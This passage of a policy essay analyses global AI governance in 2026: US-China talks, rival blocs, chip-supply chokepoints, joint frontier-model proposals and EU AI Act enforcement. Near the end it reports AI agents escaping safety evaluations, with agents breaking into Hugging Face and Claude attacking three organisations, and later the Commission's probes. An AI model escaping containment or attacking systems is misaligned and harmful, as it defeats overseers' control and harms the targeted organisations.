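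It is too early to tell whether the Paris Call has changed behaviour, and it will be difficult to tell later. Anthropic had arranged for independent evaluation before it signed, so further evaluations will not show that the Call caused them. The repository would be a better test, because OpenAI would have little commercial reason to act alone in publishing results, including unfavourable ones, in a format that allowed comparison with its rivals. The governments can also keep their promises on liability whatever Google or the United States decides.

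US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign. The leaders of the United Kingdom and Japan were also present, and their countries did not sign either. According to Libnanews, Japanese Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi stressed that states might supervise models in different ways. Her remark suggests that even governments friendly to the project do not want a common regime yet.

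### American refusals and the channel with China

The United States signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in November 2023, together with China and some two dozen other countries. Under a new administration, it refused to sign a declaration at the Paris summit in February 2025 that about sixty countries supported, including China. That September Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected every effort by international bodies to assert central control over AI. Trump repeated this position at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, opposing "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The White House instead has a voluntary accord on AI, which lasts only as long as its participants wish to comply.

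The US government is more willing to talk to China, the one country that could overtake it. In September, Trump and Xi agreed on an AI dialogue, which the White House calls the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue. The name is misleading, because Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, and the Chinese government's version refers to an AI dialogue. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions, which otherwise closely agree on the dialogue and the channel for AI incidents.

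Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first round in September. Bessent has suggested that later talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to groups outside governments, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither side had explained who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a social media commentary linked to China's state broadcaster, 玉渊谭天 expected the two sides to discuss at the November talks what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens if one side keeps quiet.

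The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the second round was due on 27 November. It is not clear whether the meeting went ahead or what it decided.

A week earlier in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi had reached their understanding on keeping humans involved in military decisions. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included it. In the same week, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips and tightened its scrutiny of chip exports to several other countries, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. So the understanding did not slow the competition, and without a text or inspectors, outsiders cannot tell whether it has changed any weapon system. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that before the September summit Trump said of AI, "I want to leave it exactly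 where it is", and added that China agreed.

Weaker states took no part in any of these talks. Their September appeal does not explain the dialogue either, because senior American and Chinese officials had met and promised further talks on AI safety on 20 September, the day before the appeal was launched. The two governments had also been discussing an emergency channel since May. The channel's design still matters to weaker states, because it might not give them the incident reports that the 22 leaders wanted all governments to share. An American-Chinese channel would warn the Chinese government about a runaway American model, but might not warn Kenya's.

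China says it wants both kinds of forum. Its foreign ministry called the dialogue an important pathway for global AI governance and, in the same statement, asked for the UN to have the central role, according to Yeni Şafak. The Chinese commentary on the November agenda also mentions letting more countries be heard. China risks little by supporting a central UN role while the United States is sure to refuse it. China's own conduct would be easier to judge if the UN proposed a limit that applied to DeepSeek or Alibaba.

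### Two blocs and the price of membership

The leading states also compete for members. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, with a planned headquarters in Shanghai, and it had 29 signatories a year later. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a coalition to secure supplies of minerals, chips and other AI inputs. Kazakhstan has joined both.

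Competition of this kind can help a weaker state, because each bloc has a reason to offer it something for joining. Washington may want to end that option. Reuters reported on a draft American letter telling states to choose between the two blocs. The letter was only a draft, and other officials have taken a softer line. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said in December that the administration was not forcing Indo-Pacific countries into an "existential choice" between Washington and Beijing, though he was discussing the military balance rather than AI (The Korea Times, *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, 2026).

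An invented example shows when a country would lose from an ultimatum to choose one bloc. Suppose it gains 3 from Pax Silica, through easier access to chips, and 2 from WAICO, through help with models and training. If it can join both, it gains 5. If it has to choose and neither offer improves, it stays in Pax Silica and loses 2. China might respond by offering more than 3, and the United States might then raise its own offer. The bidding stops when one of them has offered as much as the country's membership is worth to it. If membership is worth 4 to China and 6 to the United States, the country joins Pax Silica for slightly more than 4, which is still less than the 5 it had before. It gains from the ultimatum only if both China and the United States value its membership at more than 5.

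Few countries matter that much to both sides. An oil-rich state with money for data centres or a state with rare minerals might. A small state that neither side needs would lose one of its two memberships, so it has the strongest interest in keeping both organisations open to everyone.

Even a country that bargains well will probably receive chips, loans or data centres. It could instead ask for restraint, such as a promise that American developers will let outsiders test their models before release. But that promise would benefit every country, whereas a data centre would belong to the country that bargained for it, so a government with one chance to bargain has good reason to choose the data centre. Rivalry therefore gives some weaker states better terms for access to AI but does little to limit the leading states. It can also make limits harder to obtain. Mint reports that weeks before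 the September summit, Trump had asked American companies not to slow down, so that they would keep their lead over China.

The blocs' own rules are unlikely to make up for this. Pax Silica is about supplies and gives its members no say over what OpenAI trains. Votes in WAICO could decide what WAICO does, but they would limit a Chinese developer only if China had agreed to carry out the decisions at home. Under a consensus rule, China could also block any decision it disliked. Neither bloc has given a leading state an evident reason to hold back a model.

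### Whether swing states can broker the rules

States that both sides want and neither controls are sometimes called swing states. Optimists argue that because Washington and Beijing each distrust any text the other proposes, a swing state might write one that both could accept. The September appeal brought together governments from both camps, including Kazakhstan, and several signatories have since opened talks of their own. Australia, a member of Pax Silica, agreed in November to set up an AI dialogue with China on safety, governance and applications, according to 聯合新聞網's *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制*. The Netherlands and China issued a joint statement supporting international rules and a UN role for military AI, as El Balad reported in *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*. At the same meeting, the Dutch foreign minister said that export controls were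 for his country to decide and rejected an American bill to tighten them.

Those agreements are promises to talk and don't oblige Chinese companies to do anything. China would gain from better relations with the Netherlands, where ASML is based, even if it had no interest in AI safety.

The pessimistic argument is that the two leading AI powers will settle whatever matters to them in private and present the result to everyone else, as the United States and the European Community did in the world trade talks. The history of nuclear weapons gives this argument some support. Ireland began to press the UN for a ban on the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958 and won a unanimous resolution in 1961. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 grew out of identical drafts that the United States and the Soviet Union presented in 1967. States without nuclear weapons did win changes, including a stronger promise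 by the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament in good faith. But the treaty required inspections only in the states without the weapons. Ireland had helped to set the agenda, and the superpowers took it up because a ban on new nuclear states suited them both.

In 2026 the pessimists have the better case on who decides. The United States and China chose the subjects of their dialogue, and reached their understanding on military AI, without any other government taking part. But they have decided very little, so swing states may still be able to influence the details. By the Chinese account, the two sides had yet to agree on what counts as a major risk, and an incident channel can't work properly until they do. A group of states with good testing institutes could draft such definitions. The Paris signatories have already promised a common framework for evaluation that covers hacking, weapons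 and loss of control. If Washington and Beijing borrowed from it to avoid a dispute, weaker states would have influenced which incidents the two report, though not how large a model they train.

The next attempt will probably come from the United Kingdom. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to broker a global AI agreement while the country chairs the G20 in 2027, according to Stanciuc. Unlike the Paris meeting, the G20 has both leading states, the United States and China, as full members. It also works by consensus, so either of them could block an agreement.

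## Leverage from chip supplies and jointly built models

Outside consensus bodies such as the G20, a few weaker states could pressure the United States without its consent, because it cannot make AI chips alone. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but TSMC makes them in Taiwan with Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals, then joins them to memory mostly from South Korea.

### Five stages of the supply chain

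The table gives the largest supplier at each stage and the time a buyer would need to find or build a substitute. The times are rough estimates based on how long comparable machines and factories have taken to build.

| Stage | Largest supplier and share | Time to replace | Who can stop exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | Netherlands, 100% of extreme-ultraviolet machines | About 10 years | Dutch government; US government in some cases |
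| Chemicals and equipment | Japan, about 90% of light-sensitive coatings | 1–3 years for chemicals, longer for equipment | Japanese government; US government for some equipment |
| Fabrication | Taiwan, 92% of the most advanced logic chips | 4–6 years | Taiwanese government; US government for chips made with American technology |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea, about 80% | 2–4 years | South Korean government; US government for sales to China |
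| Chip design | United States, about 90% of AI graphics processors | 1–3 years | US government |

The shares in the top and bottom rows, for ASML and Nvidia, come from Gizmodo. ASML's extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines print circuits with light of such a short wavelength that glass absorbs it, so they use mirrors instead of lenses. Only the German company Zeiss makes mirrors precise enough. Germany could not easily use this position on its own, because such parts normally need no export licence to move within the EU. ASML shipped its first EUV prototypes in 2006, but chipmakers did not begin mass production with the technology until 2019. Two American start-ups, Substrate and xLight, have raised hundreds of millions of dollars to develop alternatives, and the Trump administration backs xLight, according to Finviz's *ASML's Latest EUV Breakthrough Puts Would-Be Rivals Further Behind*.

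Chemicals are easier to replace than chips. In 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened exports of three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Korean factories kept running by using stockpiles and other sources, and Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023. Building a new chip factory takes years. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and reached volume production there in late 2024, using a process one generation behind its best in Taiwan. The only maker of high-bandwidth memory outside South Korea is the American company Micron, which could not quickly replace South Korean supply.

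The United States, the leading state, itself controls the chokepoint in chip design. Nvidia's main rivals, including AMD and Google, are also American, so if Washington cut off a weaker state's access to Nvidia's chips, that state could not turn to those companies instead.

### Weaponised interdependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain how such positions become power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Networks of trade, finance and communication tend to run through a few hubs, since each new user gains most by joining the hub that others already use. A state can use a hub to monitor what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or to shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either, the state needs legal jurisdiction over the hub and institutions capable of using it.

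One of their cases is SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. American officials used its data to trace terrorist money after the attacks of September 2001, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure. In 2018 the EU wanted Iran's banks to stay connected, but the United States threatened sanctions and SWIFT cut off several of them. Although SWIFT is in Europe, it had more to fear from the United States than from the EU, and ASML is in a similar position.

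### What a cut-off would do over time

Because installed chips keep working, cutting off chip supplies slows the growth of a leading state's compute long before it reduces the total. In a hypothetical example, a leading state starts with 100 units of compute, and chip factories would normally add 80 units in the first year, 120 in the second and 180 in the third.

| What suppliers withhold | Compute after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
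|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 180 | 300 | 480 |
| New lithography machines | 180 | 260 | 340 |
| New machines and servicing | 180 | 240 | 280 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 120 | 120 | 120 |

Without new lithography machines, the factories still make 80 units a year with the ones they have. If ASML also stops servicing those machines, output falls to 60 units in the second year and 40 in the third. Cutting off memory works fastest. If stocks last three months, the factories make 20 more units and then stop. Even then, the leader has more compute than at the start, and the total declines only as chips fail or become too costly to run. A hundred-day training run already under way would finish in all four cases.

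Buyers also adapt, as China has. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine there, so Chinese chipmakers use older deep-ultraviolet machines. They now have at least 340, more than double the number at the end of 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. Industry insiders estimate that only about 40% of the advanced chips made this way are usable, compared with the usual 80%. Chinese AI chips are therefore scarcer and more expensive, but SMIC, the country's largest chipmaker, still produces them. Domestic suppliers' share of China's spending on chipmaking tools has risen from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter.

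Advance warning of a cutoff also helps the buyer, who can stockpile equipment. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that two Chinese memory companies have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. Servicing is harder to stockpile, and without ASML's engineers the share of usable chips would start to fall within 12 to 18 months.

Withholding supplies could still change a leader's decision about a treaty if the leader were nearly indifferent between joining and racing. But the suppliers would have to hold out for a year or more before the leader felt much effect, and they would suffer too, because the factories that make chips for OpenAI also supply European data centres.

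### What the United States could do in return

American export rules can stop a Dutch chipmaking machine with American parts or technology from going to China, but they cannot make the Netherlands send one to Taiwan. If the Dutch refused to supply American chipmakers or TSMC, the United States could withhold parts from ASML, which makes much of its EUV light source in San Diego. But by withholding parts, the United States would further reduce the supply of machines it wanted.

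Washington would therefore probably retaliate elsewhere. Brookings expects that even a cautious joint effort by middle powers could meet tighter conditions on advanced chips and cloud services, tariffs on semiconductors, or pressure through security relationships. The US government already brought its support for Ukraine into talks over ASML in 2023, according to IEP Bocconi's *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip*. Guywj, a critic of relying on single chokepoints, argues in *The Future's Not Set* that ASML has increased American pressure on the Netherlands, because the United States can escalate in defence, finance and trade at once.

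A supplier that withholds its products also loses income. Tech Policy Press' *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* notes that less than 1% of ASML's 2025 revenue came from Europe and that its largest customer is TSMC. To slow American AI, the Dutch government would therefore have to refuse machines to Taiwan, which has no frontier developer and depends on American arms. Bakolia's *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle* reports that ASML expects sales of €44–45 billion in 2026, about a fifth of them to China. A ban on sales to China would put around €9 billion a year at risk, whereas a ban aimed at American AI could affect much of the other €35 billion. ASML makes up roughly a quarter of the Amsterdam stock exchange's value, according to Takshashila Institution's *ASML's Blowout Quarter Is a Geopolitical Signal* (2026), and the Dutch government has committed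 €2.5 billion to infrastructure meant to keep the company in the Netherlands.

### Dutch export controls on ASML

The Netherlands has controlled ASML's exports for years, though the controls have always targeted China. In 2018 the government licensed the sale of an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. American officials could not find a way to block the sale themselves, NL Times reports, so they held at least four rounds of talks with the Dutch. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* describes lobbying by Secretary of State Mike Pompeo and a classified intelligence report that White House officials shared with the Dutch prime minister. The Dutch government did not renew the licence, and ASML never shipped the machine.

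Controls on DUV machines followed in September 2023, when the Dutch began to require licences for the more advanced models. A month later, the United States restricted two older models on its own, citing their American parts. Dutch members of parliament asked what this meant for the country's sovereignty. In September 2024, the Dutch government took over licensing of those two models. The new Dutch rules copied the American wording on lithography, according to tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*, and Washington changed its own rules at about the same time.

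Domino Theory's *Dutch Aim to Create Strategic Autonomy With Chip Gear Export Controls* interprets the 2024 change as an attempt to regain autonomy. That is partly right, since ASML could now apply to its own government for licences. But the Dutch regained control over individual licences by adopting most of the policy they were being pressed to accept.

The Dutch government also had its own reasons. The trade minister said in 2024 that the decision was for Dutch security, and ABI Research's *Dutch Defense Minister Accuses China of Using Cyber Espionage* notes that Dutch intelligence services had publicly accused the Chinese government of hacking that February. The EUV case is the strongest evidence that the controls mainly served American policy, because the Dutch had approved the sale before the pressure began. By the stricter definition of binding, the United States bound the Netherlands.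 For the later controls, American pressure is harder to separate from Dutch concern about China.

The 2026 dispute shows more clearly where the two governments' interests differ. A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would extend the controls to most remaining DUV machines. If allies didn't adopt matching rules within a limited period, the United States would impose its own on their companies. In May, in answers published as *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma, 2026), Trade Minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that each country was responsible for its own export controls. He explained that EU rules require officials to judge each application on its merits, without singling out a country. By November he was promising that if Congress passed the act, he would ask Washington not to enforce it.

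Dutch objections have not stopped the bill. On 3 December it received the last approval it needed in Congress to be added to the annual defence legislation, which has passed every year for half a century, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. An earlier version would have banned servicing restricted machines, but the new text allows it with American permission. This concession is valuable because ASML's finance chief had warned that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14–15%. American toolmakers also sell to China, so Dutch diplomacy may not be the only reason for the change.

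ASML could face penalties from the United States for disobeying the act and from China for obeying it. Sjoerdsma (2026) told parliament in June that a Chinese decree allows countermeasures against foreign laws that apply outside their own territory, and that China plans to list organisations that help to implement such laws.

During the dispute over Greenland, the Dutch think tank DenkWerk proposed limiting ASML's exports to pressure the United States, as NL Times reported in *Block U.S. from EU markets, restrict ASML exports, Dutch think tank urges*. Umair Ghori argues in Bond University's *Why Netherlands, not Washington or Beijing, may shape AI's future* that the Dutch could gain leverage by signalling that they might relax their controls on China. Carrying out the second threat would hurt the Netherlands less, because ASML would gain sales. But it would also give China more compute, which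 might frighten Washington into a concession on trade or access but would give the United States another reason to race.

### Pooling chokepoints

A group of suppliers would be harder to punish than the Netherlands alone. guywj proposes that middle powers first pool their assets, including Dutch lithography, Japanese equipment, Korean memory, Canadian and Norwegian energy, and German industrial data, and then bargain together for access to frontier models. If the coalition held, its members could use the same organisation to build a model, and if it failed, they would have lost little in finding out.

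The United States would have strong reasons to make separate offers to individual members. South Korea and Japan rely on American forces for their defence, and each would gain if it kept selling while other suppliers stopped. Export control is also a national power within the EU, so European governments could not assume that the Netherlands would act on their behalf. IEP Bocconi notes that the Dutch received little EU support when they were under pressure. A treaty could commit members to act together and penalise those who defected, but governments would have to sign it before a crisis began.

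### Building a frontier model together

Weaker states might need less leverage if they had a frontier model of their own. Suppose access to American models is worth 10 to a group of states, and their best alternative is worth 2. The United States could attach conditions that reduced the value of access by up to 8 before they preferred the alternative. A joint model worth 7 would lower that limit to 3. The model would help them even if it never matched the best American one, though the benefit has to justify the cost of building it.

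ECFR proposes a "capability club" in which the EU, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea would pool their research, computing centres and data. Europe could let partners use its planned AI gigafactories in exchange for money and access to their own facilities. Members would share the resulting systems with poorer countries, which often have to choose between American and Chinese suppliers. ECFR hopes for cheaper approaches, and points to a search for breakthroughs that France and Germany announced in November 2025. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), from Oxford, is more optimistic about current methods. It argues that existing and planned compute in countries like the club's proposed members could probably support a frontier model within a few years, though keeping up would take much more investment.

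Apertus, an open Swiss language model, shows on a small scale that countries can share the work of running a model. In *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, Taylor and Tan (2025) describe how an international group of laboratories and cloud companies pooled computing resources to offer Apertus worldwide. They compare what middle powers should do next to the creation of Airbus, which European governments set up to compete with Boeing. However, a frontier model needs far more chips and money than Apertus.

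*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), written just after the June order that took Fable 5 offline, gives the most detailed costing. It estimates that reaching the frontier would cost about $500 billion over four years, but stresses that its figures are educated guesses.

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to limit political opposition, such as energy subsidies | $80 billion |
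| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Temporary compute while building | $25 billion |
| Energy and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Access to foreign AI agents | $3 billion |

The items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion. The largest item would pay for about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips. If the EU built all seven gigafactories in its current tender with 100,000 chips each, it would have less than a quarter as many. Even so, the yearly cost would be under a fifth of what five American companies expect to spend on capital projects in 2026.

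In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI, Leicht estimated that a six-month delay would add at least $100 billion to the project's cost as chips became scarcer and American laboratories pulled ahead. By that estimate, a project starting in December 2026 would need at least $600 billion. Brookings estimates that a less ambitious effort in industrial AI would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, and finds that the most plausible European and national funds could provide only tens of billions.

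Leicht would start with the EU, Canada and Australia. He would welcome Britain, Japan and South Korea but doubts that they would risk their ties with Washington. Members would irrevocably commit most of the money at the outset, so that the United States could not buy them off one at a time. A private company structured like a frontier laboratory would do the work and deal with one senior official from each government.

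The project would need American chips, and Washington could block them. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield" in which members would restrict supplies of lithography machines, materials and perhaps memory if the United States stopped chip sales. This is a more plausible use of those supplies than trying to halt American AI, because the coalition would ask only that Nvidia keep selling to willing customers, and Nvidia would have reason to lobby for that. American officials might also think the project too unlikely to succeed to be worth opposing. But members would be using their best leverage to protect the project, leaving little for anything else.

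Leicht sets out this plan in detail but does not expect anyone to carry it out. Treasuries would have to risk $500 billion on what they still see as a speculative bet, while facing pressure from Washington and from voters worried about AI. He would prefer that states secure access to American models and use them well, as Leicht and Ball (2026) also advise in *The Race Worth Winning*. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht warns that governments that protect weaker domestic models from competition could make the rest of their economies uncompetitive.

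He also rejects a cheaper model a few months behind the frontier. He argues that if Washington closed off the best models, followers could no longer study them and having the second-best model would not protect anyone, while if Washington kept them on sale, countries could buy them. This overlooks the possibility that American models remain available but on worse terms. *Three theses on AI value capture*, from Silicon Continent, makes a similar case for a shared open model to the one that applies here, which is that even an inferior model would limit what the seller could demand. Downloadable Chinese models already serve this purpose, and Z.ai released a new one the day after the June order, Lawfare reports. A democratic coalition would have to decide how much extra it would pay to avoid depending on China.

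If the coalition reached the frontier, it would have some chance of winning a race, unlike most weaker states, so it could offer to stop training if the United States and China also stopped. But until the three agreed, the project would add another competitor and might make the others speed up. ECFR observes that most middle powers put innovation ahead of regulation, so the coalition would begin with development and might turn to governance later.

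### Forethought's bargain for American allies

Forethought advises America's allies against building frontier models because it thinks they are unlikely to catch up. It proposes that they use America's need for help against China as leverage. Britain, the EU, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would supply chips and diplomatic and military support. In return, their companies would get frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American ones, their armed forces would get comparable access, and the allies would share in new technologies.

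Allies could strengthen their position by hosting data centres for American developers, using enough American AI that cutting off their access would be expensive, and buying shares in the developers. Forethought hopes that allies would then keep much of the economic gain, because AI needs factories, skilled people and trusted brands, many of which are outside the United States.

The bargain depends on the allies' threat to leave. If Washington refused access, allies would turn to China for AI and might sell it the chips and machines they now send to America. Forethought concedes that this is far outside current political debate. Chatham House describes a simpler option, in which a country commits fully to one superpower in exchange for guaranteed access and protection. That would require less of the country, but having given up the alternative, it would have little leverage over its protector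 if the terms changed.

The threat to turn to China is least credible from the states whose cooperation matters most. Taiwan would endanger itself by helping China's chip industry, and European governments would be turning to a partner of Russia. Washington would believe the threat only if these governments saw losing access to AI as a worse danger than those risks. A country might more credibly threaten to reduce its cooperation with the United States or to buy Chinese models for civilian use, but these threats would win fewer concessions.

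Forethought's more radical ideas concern what happens once the United States no longer needs its allies. Allies could ask for the means to disable American data centres if Washington withdrew access, similar to the chip escrow that Patell and Guest suggest. They could also ask developers to build superintelligent systems that refuse to help any government dominate other countries. This would bind the United States only if American officials could not retrain or replace the systems, and Forethought admits that such a permanent transfer of power to AI might seem insane to them. Inspectors would also have to confirm that nobody could defeat the AI by force, which is much harder than checking a training run.

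### Winning access and limiting development

Most of these proposals would give weaker states better access to AI without slowing anyone down. A developer that sells to Europe gains revenue, so an access deal can benefit both sides. Leicht proposes compute for access, in which a country hosts a large data centre and receives the same models as the American market. He thinks a country able to build a gigawatt of capacity in one to two years could probably get such terms, and that the developer would then lobby Washington to respect them. Such a deal also helps the developer grow faster.

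Supplier countries have the same reason to prefer access to models over restraint as the countries that both blocs are courting, and they would lose more by pursuing restraint. A supplier that withheld machines to enforce a cap on training would suffer losses itself and face American retaliation, but the Netherlands could get guaranteed access to models with a much smaller threat. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht calls export controls on ASML's machines to slow AI a desperation move that would go against Dutch and European economic interests.

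Suppliers could ask for something between the two, such as outside testing of new models or inspection of large data centres, as a condition of continued sales. Either would burden a leading state far less than a halt. Suppliers have information that inspectors would need. ASML knows where it has installed its machines, and the memory makers know roughly how much high-bandwidth memory they have sold and to whom. If buyers agreed or the law required reporting, these companies could help estimate how many AI chips exist while still filling every order. Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect may therefore be more useful to weaker states than the chokepoint effect, since monitoring does the supplier little harm and gives the United States less reason to retaliate.

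## Binding AI companies through national law and market access

A government with no chips or machines to withhold can still bar a foreign developer from selling a model in its market unless the developer meets certain conditions. Unlike a treaty, such a rule doesn't need the US government's consent, because it binds the company directly. Governments regulate imported cars and medicines in the same way.

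The strength of a state's threat to close its market depends on how much profit the company makes there. Suppose a developer makes 30% of its profit in the EU and 0.1% in Kenya. It will accept EU conditions that cost it less than its EU profit and leave if they cost more, but it will leave Kenya over almost any condition. The EU is therefore the main test of what sales conditions can achieve.

### What the AI Act requires

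The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers companies that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market, wherever they are based. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), placing a model on the market means supplying it there for the first time in the course of business, whether for payment or free. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* lists downloads, cloud services, phone apps and website chatbots among the ways to do this.

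Every developer must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. The Act presumes that a model above its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP carries "systemic risk", meaning that it could do serious harm on a large scale, although the developer can argue that its model is an exception. Developers of these models must notify the Commission. Article 55, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (European Union, 2024), also requires them to:

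- evaluate the model, including by having testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, sale or use;
- report serious incidents without undue delay;
- protect the model against theft and intrusion.

A Code of Practice published in July 2025 turns these broad duties into procedures. Signatories write a safety framework, test each model before release, report the results to the Commission's AI Office, and report incidents by set deadlines. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Mistral signed it, but Meta refused. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) points out that the Act still binds companies that don't sign. But those companies can choose another way to comply, and Schwab and colleagues note that the EU has no official technical standard for these models yet. They also find that even the EU does not insist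 on outside testers.

### The Commission's powers and the first investigations

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply. According to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Commission can first demand documents, then gain access to a model to evaluate it, and finally order the company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from sale. If a company offers to fix a problem, the Commission can make the offer legally binding.

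The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent, that would be more than €9 billion. A company that earns a fifth of its revenue in Europe would risk far more revenue from a year's exclusion than from the maximum fine.

So far the European Commission has mostly talked to developers. Its document *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions as its first choice, with formal powers for when they fail. The Commission also has few staff for this work. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff to supervise these models by 2030.

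The first serious test concerns AI agents that escaped from safety evaluations in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations after a testing partner mistakenly gave it real internet access. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that the AI Office asked both companies in October for information about their security, outside evaluation and monitoring. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that each company received two requests and that the Commission had their replies by 24 November. The Commission wants to know how many incidents occurred, which ones affected European companies, and how the developers have since changed their risk assessments.

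On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January. The Commission has publicly confirmed only the requests for information. It has fined neither company, and it is not publicly known whether the requests led either one to change how it tests models. Both companies also had their own reasons to improve security after such public failures.

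A formal case could take years. The Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, under another digital law in December 2023 and fined it in December 2025. At that pace, a case opened in January 2027 would end in early 2029. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, the largest training runs would be about 25 times as big by then. The Commission can accept binding promises sooner, so a settlement may be more useful than a fine.

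### The Brussels effect

EU law can also change what companies do outside Europe. Anu Bradford, a legal scholar at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect in 2012. She argues that one jurisdiction's rules spread through the market under five conditions:

1. Its market is too large for companies to give up.
2. Its regulators have the expertise and powers to enforce the rules.
3. Its government wants stricter rules than others do.
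4. The rules apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers.
5. Companies find it cheaper to follow one standard everywhere than to maintain several.

An EU rule has a de facto effect when companies apply it worldwide for their own convenience, and a de jure effect when other governments copy it into law. The EU's 2018 data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), had both effects. Many companies rebuilt their systems for storing data and obtaining consent, and many countries passed similar laws.

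Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, expected a de facto Brussels effect to be particularly likely at large American companies whose systems the AI Act would classify as high-risk. Fewer governments have copied the Act than its supporters hoped. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* singles out Peru and finds similar laws in preparation only in Canada and Brazil. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, thinks the Act's influence abroad looks more like experimentalist governance, in which jurisdictions try different rules and learn from one another.

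For frontier models, Europe meets the first and fourth conditions fairly well. The second is doubtful while the AI Office is so small. The main dispute is about the fifth.

### Whether compliance stops at the border

Schwab and colleagues describe both sides of this dispute. Joel Christoph argues that AI compliance is divisible, meaning that a developer can sell the same model everywhere but give European customers and officials more documents about it, which costs little once the model exists. He partly exempts frontier models from this argument, since rules on reducing risk may eventually require changes to the model itself. Even then, the EU would have to specify those rules early enough to influence development.

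Marie Iradukunda of the ILINA Program, an African research group on AI safety, argues that the Code's safety measures already apply to the model itself. Making a different model for each market would be expensive, so signatories will follow the Code worldwide.

Suppose the developer with profits of 30 in Europe and 70 elsewhere must adopt a safeguard in Europe that makes its model less useful and costs it 5% of its profit wherever it applies. Using the safeguard everywhere costs 5, while using it only in Europe costs 1.5 plus the expense of maintaining a second version. The safeguard therefore spreads worldwide only if the second version costs more than 3.5. If the safeguard costs 20% of profit, that threshold rises to 14. So the more a rule restrains a developer, the more the developer gains by confining it to Europe.

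The cost of a second version depends on what the rule requires.

| Requirement | Can the developer confine it to Europe? |
|---|---|
| A report to the regulator | Yes, at almost no cost |
| A filter or age check in an app | Yes, by checking the user's location |
| Safety tests before release | Partly, because the results apply to the same model everywhere |
| A change in how the model is trained | Only by training or adjusting a second version |
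| A limit on the size of models on sale | Yes, by selling a smaller or older model in Europe |

Companies' behaviour in Europe so far gives more support to Christoph. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about a month, then restored it with an age check, clearer privacy notices and a way to object to the use of personal data in training. It did not have to build a new model. Google released its Bard chatbot in the EU in July 2023, almost four months after releasing it in the United States and Britain.

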